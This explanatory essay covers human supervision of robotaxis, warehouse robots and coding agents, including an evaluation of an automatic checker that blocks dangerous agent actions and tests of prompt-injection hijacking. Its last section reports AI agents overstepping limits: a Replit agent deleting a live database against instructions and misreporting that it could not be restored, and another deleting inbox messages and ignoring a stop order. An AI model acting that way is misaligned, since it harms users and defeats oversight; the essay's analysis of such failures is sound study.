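Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in minor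 outages.

On an ordinary day, a confirmation request causes little delay because someone is usually free to answer it. During the blackout, each new request delayed the answer to every request behind it. A rule that weighs the benefit of one request against the staff time needed for one review leaves out this delay, which grows with the number of other cars waiting for answers.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, given in an account of a March 2026 hearing, counts stoppages rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco traces it to the 1,593 stoppages in data that Waymo gave the state's utilities regulator. A Waymo spokesperson told the paper that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, which makes about two stoppages for each car. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San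 Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

The effects on other people were serious by any count. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, though a city supervisor said that state law now requires an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, so a firefighter's call about a blocked street was competing with the cars' requests for help.

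Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports him, since the cars could cross dark junctions but were waiting for permission. Still, operations and software can't be fully separated here, because engineers wrote the rule that made the cars ask and decided where they would wait.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses on where the cars waited. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver wouldn't may be closer to Level 3 than Level 4, because it depends on a person to help it get moving again. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum requirement for a safe fallback. The current definition accepts a stop in the lane, which may protect the passenger but trap an ambulance behind the car.

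Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested other possible causes, including poor methods for sorting and assigning requests. A first-come, first-served queue would give a car blocking a fire engine the same priority as one waiting on a quiet street. When cars block each other, staff may also have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

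Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting help. It told the city that it had also created a way to prioritise urgent problems and had given its hotline staff more training. The fleet-wide message will probably help most in another blackout, because it removes the need for the requests that caused the backlog. It helps less when cars need guidance on something else. During the blackout, for example, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car can't interpret an officer's gestures just from knowing that the power is out. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions.

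Reducing the number of cars on the road works for a wider range of emergencies. Zoox wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available or brings in more staff. During the blackout, Waymo at first kept its San Francisco service running so that passengers could finish their trips, but eventually suspended it and sent cars back to their depots in groups. A company could refuse new trips as soon as the wait for remote help passed a set limit, while still letting current passengers finish theirs.

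None of this works if the phone network fails as well, as it might in an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A useful test for such a permit would be to cut off remote help to much of the fleet for an hour, under controlled conditions, and count how many cars block a street.

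## How do warehouses divide work between robots and people?

A warehouse company can design the building around its robots and decide who may enter, while a driverless car has to cope with whatever street it is in, including any cyclists. In many Amazon warehouses, wheeled robots carry fabric shelves across a floor marked with a grid of codes. They bring the shelves to stations around the edge, where people or robot arms add and remove items.

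*Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of ISO's safety standard for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4), excludes public roads and specifies how to prepare the area where the trucks run. That preparation is expensive. In the BBC's *How robots are taking over warehouse work*, the property lawyer Sarah Bolton says fully automating a warehouse costs hundreds of millions of pounds and requires a building with strong floors and large spaces without columns.

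Warehouse work is also repetitive. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Amazon robot that puts items onto shelves, reports that people do this job by hand more than 14 billion times a year. Engineers can therefore collect thousands of failures in a few weeks, which a robotaxi company cannot safely do.

Stopping in place is also usually a safe fallback for a warehouse robot. A robot that stops halfway across the floor delays some orders, but it has no passengers and doesn't block an ambulance. One exception is a robot that has pinned someone against a wall and must move to release them.

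These conditions let warehouses automate early. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had more than 200,000 of its wheeled robots by the end of 2019 (O'Brien, 2019, *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt*). It received its millionth robot in June 2025 (BTW Media, *Amazon robotics at one million machines*).

### Protecting people without relying on their attention

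A warehouse robot can injure someone or do its job badly. Companies handle the risk of injury mainly with physical protections that work whether or not anyone is watching. A version of the truck standard published by SIST (2020) defined a driverless truck as one whose safe operation "does not depend on an operator".

The simplest protection is to keep people and robots apart. ISO defines a confined zone as an enclosed space meant to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone as one meant to keep out anyone without authorisation. According to the vendor Fabrico, a robotic truck in a confined zone may run with fewer protections, but where people share the floor it must detect anyone in its path and stop before touching them. The manufacturer certifies the truck, while the company that installs or operates it is responsible for the routes, zones and risk assessment.

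People sometimes have to enter the robots' fenced area. O'Brien describes Amanda Taillon, an Amazon worker in Connecticut who goes in to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She wears a belt that makes the nearest robots halt and tells the others to slow down or take another route. The robots can weigh half a ton, and she can't always see the ones she hears moving, so it's important that the belt works without her having to spot them.

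On a floor shared with people, a truck can carry a laser scanner, a kind of device ISO calls a virtual bumper, which uses reflected light to measure the distance to nearby objects. When a person enters the zone it covers, the truck stops, slows or changes its path. If the scanner misses the person, a pressure-sensitive bumper can stop the truck on contact. A stop triggered by a protective device is called a protective stop, to distinguish it from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button.

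The scanner has to see far enough ahead for the truck to stop in time. If v is the truck's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, it travels

vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs about 1.6 metres. At twice the speed it needs 5.4 metres, so a manager who speeds up the trucks without extending the scanner's zone has removed the protection.

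Robot arms can use speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm slows down as a person approaches and stops if she comes too close. The required distance includes how far she could walk before the arm stops, as well as how far the arm moves. Leaving out a margin for measurement error, it is

S = vₚ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vₐtᵣ + b,

where vₚ is her speed, vₐ the arm's speed, tᵣ the reaction time, tₛ the stopping time and b the distance the arm travels while braking. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop needs a gap of 1.1 metres. If it slows to a quarter of that speed and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, about 0.36 metres is enough.

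The last protection limits how hard the robot can push or squeeze, so that contact doesn't cause an injury. These limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now incorporates that document, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains. Part 1 covers the robot and its manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the installed application and the company that assembles it. The changes also include a new test of maximum force for one class of robots and new cybersecurity requirements, according to ANSI, the US standards body.

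The revised standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to the manufacturer IDEC. The new term is more accurate because the danger depends on the job. A robot arm that is safe to work beside while it moves cardboard boxes becomes dangerous if it holds a knife.

None of these protections requires anyone to stay alert for hours, which people do badly. They still depend on people to choose the right distances, maintain the sensors and keep the gates shut. They also don't check whether the work is done correctly. A scanner that stops a truck before it hits a person won't detect that the truck is carrying the wrong shelf.

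### When the robot can't finish the job

Warehouses largely rely on robots to request help when they need it. A robot that fails to grasp, scan or place an item can try again, set the item aside, or hand the task to a nearby worker or a remote operator. Amazon's stowing robot does most of these things, and Hudson and colleagues published its results from 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

A person first checks each item for damage and takes out kinds the robot can't handle, such as liquids. One person can supply three robots, each with a buffer of 32 items. Cameras photograph the shelf, and software chooses which item to place, in which compartment and how. The robot inserts the item directly if there is free space, and otherwise pushes the other items aside with a thin metal plank.

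After using the plank, the robot checks by touch whether the gap it has made is wide enough for the item in its gripper. If the gap is too narrow, the robot returns the item to the buffer for another try. Hudson and colleagues call this an unproductive attempt, and they class an attempt as a defect if something falls, breaks or ends up badly placed.

| Outcome | All attempts | Direct insertion or stacking | Pushing items aside first |
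|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Unproductive, item kept | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

About two-thirds of the failures were unproductive attempts, which only wasted time. A person had to fix the defects. The robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed, a 4.8% defect rate means each robot produces about 13 defects an hour, or one every five minutes, so staff could still have a lot to clean up despite a success rate of nearly 86%.

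Most defects were dropped items, often because the robot did not detect that an insertion was failing. In one case, a stuffed toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent and slid to the floor. The toy was so soft that the robot's force sensors barely registered the problem. A robot that relies on its own checks to decide when to get help can fail without getting any, as can a software agent that is confidently wrong.

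Amazon's target also affected the number of defects. In 4.8% of attempts, the robot failed to clear away the elastic bands that hold items in. It tried to insert the item anyway, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only one to four extra seconds. But these attempts caused 19% of all drops. About 15% of them (716 in 4,800) ended in a drop, compared with roughly 3% of other attempts. If a worker needs a minute to deal with each dropped item, every such attempt adds an average of nine seconds to her work, which a target based on the robot's items per hour does not count. Hudson and colleagues say this behaviour needs to change, and they are developing a model to abort risky insertions.

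A newer version of the planning software predicts whether each attempt will succeed and chooses the one with the best expected rate,

q(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − q)N/(T + t₀).

Here q is the chance of success, N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time taken so far, and t₁ and t₀ are the times the attempt will take if it succeeds and if it fails. In a randomised comparison, the new planner raised one robot's rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. But the formula counts every failure only as lost time. Direct insertions that ended in a defect took 10 seconds on average, while those where the robot kept the item took 18, so the formula penalises dropping an item less than keeping it. Adding a penalty for each defect, based on the cost of the repair, would bring the planner closer to the rule for deciding when a review is worthwhile.

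Amazon presented a robot of this design, called Vulcan, in May 2025. The company says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and can ask a person to take over when it can't move an item.

### Remote help for robot arms

Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes how Plus One Robotics, which makes vision software for arms that sort parcels, uses remote workers to help the arms. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, it sends an image to one of these workers, whom the company calls crew chiefs. The crew chief indicates which parcel to pick next, and the arm carries on. Erik Nieves, the chief executive, says that a stopped robot is seldom broken and usually "just confused", and that each request takes about six seconds.

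In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of these workers claims to control 20 or more robots at once. By the fan-out formula, each of 20 robots would have to work for 114 seconds between requests if each request took six seconds to answer. Nieves says the arms make at least 25 picks a minute, so they could ask for help on no more than about one pick in 48. Even at that rate, the crew chief would be answering requests without a pause. The claim is plausible for ordinary parcels, but it comes from a company that sells the service.

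A remote worker can't pick a box up off the floor, so some exceptions still need someone on site. An arm occasionally picks up two parcels at once, and the sorting machine may then send one to the wrong place. For carriers such as DHL, Plus One's system detects this with a second camera and runs the conveyor backwards to drop both parcels into a reject bin. The robot keeps working while an employee deals with the bin. This handoff works well because the employee doesn't have to respond within seconds.

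Companies also use people's help to train their robots. Nieves expects requests for help to fall as the software learns from them, but not to reach zero, because new products and packaging keep arriving. Plus One deliberately leaves some cases out of the training data. For example, if a box bursts, an arm could learn to put the loose contents on the conveyor one by one. That would seem to solve the problem at the arm's station but cause trouble further along, where the machines can only sort whole parcels.

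The British grocery company Ocado has a similar arrangement. Ocado Intelligent Automation's *On-Grid Robotic Pick* says that a "remote pilot" can take control of an arm when, for example, packaging is damaged. Ocado Group's *Ocado’s AI-powered robotic arms* (2025) reports that the arms picked more than 30 million items in 2024. In another announcement, Ocado Group describes them as working "without human touch". That phrase may be literally true even of items picked with a remote pilot's help, so it gives little indication of how often the arms need help.

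When the BBC visited Ocado's warehouse near Luton, 44 robotic arms were handling about 400,000 items a week, or 15% of the total. If they worked around the clock, each arm picked about 54 items an hour, compared with the theoretical maximum of 630 that Ocado advertises. James Matthews, who runs Ocado's technology business, said the company was deliberately expanding the arms' work slowly. A badly handled item could reach a customer crushed, or fall under the wheels of another robot and cause an accident.

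### The work left for people

If robots take every item they can handle, people get the rest. At Luton, that included wine bottles, which are heavy and hard to grip because of their curved surfaces. This can be much worse for workers if their employer doesn't adjust its targets. Suppose three-quarters of the items in a warehouse take a worker 12 seconds each and the rest take 24. She averages 15 seconds per item and can pick 240 an hour. Once a robot takes all the 12-second items, she can pick only 150 an hour, even though she works just as fast as before.

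A company can also give robots the tasks that are hard on people. Amazon uses Vulcan for the highest and lowest shelves, so that staff spend less time on stepladders or crouching. Hudson and colleagues estimate that giving the top rows to robots would also raise people's stowing rate by 4.5%. This division of work responds to a complaint about the earlier design from Melonee Wise, then head of a competing robot maker, who told O'Brien that Amazon's robotic shelves forced people to reach up and crouch down.

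Robots can also set the pace of people's work. When robots bring the shelves to workers, the workers no longer walk between picks, so the company can expect more picks from them. According to the investigative newsroom Reveal, as summarised by Carrier Management (2020), Amazon workers had targets of about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic sites. In George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), Amazon workers at robotic sites describe the job as less exhausting but much more repetitive, and some say they "zone out".

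When the pace is fast, each safety stop holds up more work. Beth Gutelius, a researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago who has interviewed warehouse operators, told O'Brien that workers receive safety training but find it hard to follow when productivity standards are so high. In any factory or warehouse, someone under that pressure may be tempted to prop a gate open or cover a sensor. Reliable figures on how often this happens around warehouse robots are scarce, but stops do slow work down. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a clothing retailer whose staff kept shutting robots down to correct packages by hand, losing time with every restart. Stops that affect only a small area, like the one Taillon's belt produces, should reduce the temptation because they don't halt the whole floor.

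### Are robotic warehouses safer?

Early evidence suggested that warehouses with robots were more dangerous. Between 2016 and 2019, Reveal found, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, as Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% above the rate at its other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*.

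Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, found more mixed results in a study of more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains that led to lighter duties. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day, and Burtch and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the faster pace of work.

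These results conflict less than they seem to, because Reveal and the unions counted an injury as serious if it led to missed work or restricted duties. Their totals therefore include many injuries that Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe. If severe injuries fall by 40% and non-severe injuries rise by 77%, the total rises whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about 34% of injuries at an ordinary site. Robots can therefore prevent many severe injuries while the total number of injuries rises.

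Whether an injury is classed as severe also depends partly on the employer. If a manager offers light duties to someone with a bad back instead of sending her home, the same injury is recorded as non-severe. Because Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, other differences between the sites may explain some of the results.

Amazon disputes the claim that robots make its warehouses more dangerous. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* reports company figures for 2022 that show 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites than at others. Conditions may have improved since the earlier research, but this is Amazon's own simple comparison, and here too the sites may differ in other ways. Amazon also told O'Brien that it records injuries more aggressively than its rivals. That could make it look worse than other companies,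 but it wouldn't explain a gap between its own warehouses unless some of them recorded injuries differently.

More recent figures cover all of Amazon's operations, so they can't isolate the effect of robots. People Matters' *Amazon slashes workplace injuries 43%, lost-time incidents fall 70% in recent years* gives the company's worldwide figures since 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) found that Amazon's overall injury rate fell only 10% over four years. It also put the serious injury rate at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024 at 5.9 per 100 workers, almost double the 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. The two sources use different starting years, places and types of injury, so both sets of numbers could be correct.

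Strains and sprains make up about 57% of Amazon's recorded injuries. Fences and laser scanners don't prevent them, because they come from the worker's own movements and not from contact with a robot. If the pace of work is the main cause, Amazon could reduce these injuries by lowering the hourly targets at its robotic sites, without removing any robots.

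## Do people catch the mistakes of software agents they supervise?

Software developers were the first large group to supervise AI agents every day, so most of the evidence on how well people do it comes from them. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, for example to test its work. A mistake can delete a database or publish private files within seconds.

### How developers supervise a coding agent

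A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to fix a fault in the checkout page. The agent may first propose a plan, which she can approve, correct or reject. She may also have written an allowed list of actions the agent can take without asking, such as running the shop's tests. For other actions, the software pauses and shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could by default only read files without permission and needed a person's approval to edit them or run commands.

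She can run the agent in a sandbox, which blocks it from files and networks outside a set boundary. While the agent works, she can watch and interrupt it. When it finishes, she reviews the changed lines before they go into the live shop.

Plans and permission prompts are forms of prior approval, and interruption is monitoring with veto. The last step is after-the-fact review, but the supervisor can still easily reject the change because customers haven't seen it yet. Like the fences in a warehouse, the allowed list and the isolated environment work without her attention at the moment of danger.

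Permission prompts and isolated environments both have gaps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that choosing "always allow" quietly widens what the agent can do, and that an isolated environment protects only what its owner has configured it to protect. Most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the developer little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports leave out cases where a prompt worked, so they can't show how often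 people catch mistakes.

### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. It divides Claude Code's work into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

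New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

It may seem odd that people who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more. But someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the prompt, by refusing and explaining what she wants instead. Once she has turned the prompts off, interrupting is her only way to correct it before it finishes. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that sessions all have the same number of turns. Then the average for new users is

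0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%,

and for experienced users it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

In this example, the whole rise comes from people switching off the prompts, and nobody has become more watchful. The real gap between the two kinds of session is probably smaller, so some of the rise probably has other causes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in, or take on harder tasks. People who go on to use the agent hundreds of times may also have differed from other users at the start.

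Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign of active monitoring and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic did not measure how many mistakes there were to catch, so it is unclear whether that is enough.

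The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents often failed to ask about the particular fact they were missing.

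People seem to be less involved when agents do harder tasks. In other companies' uses of Anthropic's models, some human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

### People against an automatic checker

Many developers respond to repeated permission prompts by approving almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

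The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were sound. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, but she seldom has reason to object to a command that runs the tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

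*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, which uses a language model as the first reviewer. The agent can read files and edit those in the project's folder without review. Nearly everything else goes to the model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks the blocked actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a separate reviewer agent gives final approval.

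To compare the checker with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The checker judged the same 1,053 commands.

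The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from that number.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Asking a person to review everything the checker allowed would therefore have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the checker's 116 misses had been as easy for people to catch as the other commands, the testers would have stopped about 16 of them. They stopped six, which suggests that people and the checker tend to miss the same commands, though six is a small number.

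People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. By the cost rule for reviews, such a fall more than triples the loss at which a review becomes worthwhile. The fall fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the fall could come from differences between people, since those who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

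### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a developer who could destroy her employer's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them. Low stakes are therefore unlikely to fully explain the low catch rate, which agrees with decades of vigilance experiments.

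The checker's 89% probably overstates its ability more. A command inserted into a session has nothing to do with what the user asked for, and the checker looks for that kind of mismatch. Real mistakes arise from the task itself. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent deletes the shared copies as well as the user's own. Anthropic had earlier tested the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it.

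A good checker must also let harmless actions through. In the same evaluation, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would correctly block about eight of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find real danger in one out of six, which is much easier than finding one in 1,000. As with the invoice agent, she would also need to review a random sample of the approved actions, because the checker would let about two dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, points out that reviewing more than this uses up attention that a dangerous action may need.

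Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that is worth more to customers if they can leave it running for hours. It published the comparison in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It also reported there that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company has since extended auto mode to more of its products, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan.

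Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the risk per session would be slightly higher in auto mode.

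Two outside firms also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, which cut the checker's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in material they read, and never succeeded. This result shows little about the checker, because such attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models without it.

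*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of the checker, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The checker missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because file edits inside the project bypass it. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Anthropic has strengthened the checker since it published that figure, so the result is not a miss rate for ordinary work. Still, an agent can do damage through these unchecked edits, and a developer who thinks the checker covers everything may look less closely at the finished change.

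The programmer Simon Willison, a frequent critic of agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) notes that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### When people do better

People aren't always this bad at approving actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and private data. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third wrote rules in advance for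 which kinds of action the system should allow, ask about or never take.

The rules blocked the least overreach. Yan's counts imply that they stopped roughly 40% of overreaching actions. Approving each action stopped 20 percentage points more, which puts it at about 60%, and automatic review stopped 14.5 points more, which puts it at about 54%. So people who approved every action did at least about as well as the automatic reviewer, and far better than Anthropic's testers.

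Yan's participants may have done better mainly because bad actions were common. Seven of the 18 actions (39%) were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants also answered no more than 18 prompts, written in everyday terms. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most. Together they suggest that human approval works better for a short list of actions that are likely to be wrong. That would fit Anthropic's advice that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers did so badly.

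The rules failed mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in that group, participants approved 133.

### What developers check, and what they skip

Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't catch some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, because they leave no trace in the code.

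Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people careful, though heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 responses, many because people had finished too quickly. The 61% is therefore a rough estimate for developers in general.

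Interviews give a better idea of how people review the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in the summer of 2025. Most put effort into limiting the agent beforehand, planning with it and reviewing its output, but they rarely watched it work. They usually gave it small tasks, so watching seemed unnecessary, and some found it easier to restart an agent that had gone wrong than to correct it.

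Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to check everything again in case it had changed other parts. They took four shortcuts:

- If the plan looked right, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
- They skimmed the output or the agent's summary for anything odd.
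- When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is right, but two agents can make the same mistake, as Anthropic's checker and its testers seemed to.

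Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Testing is the most defensible shortcut, because its results don't depend on whether the developer is tired. But tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and the developer may have asked the same agent to write the tests. Some developers were much stricter with important code, including one who read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and we can't tell from the interviews how many faults the shortcuts let through.

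Checking only an agent's final answer can miss a mistake in its method. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, observed scientists in a biology laboratory who were testing agents on routine analysis. One task compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent would have passed. The scientists found the problem only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

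In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right legs instead of trying to follow everything the agent did. The legs should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds and doesn't require trusting the agent's explanation, but it misses some errors. Agents sometimes shifted every label by one video frame when moving data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers, and the graph still looked plausible.

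Checking every step would have caught more, but the records are often too long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The laboratory's scientists were also unusually well placed to catch mistakes, because they were looking for faults and had reference answers. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews, and neither measured what share of mistakes people caught.

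### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its user had told it to change nothing. He discovered the loss afterwards, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Yan describes a similar failure. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

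Nothing in these cases forced the agent to follow its instructions. Watching the agent would hardly have helped the Replit user either, because a deletion can finish before a person has read the command. Software that blocked the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to watch. The damage was limited because a missing database is easy to notice and this one was recoverable.

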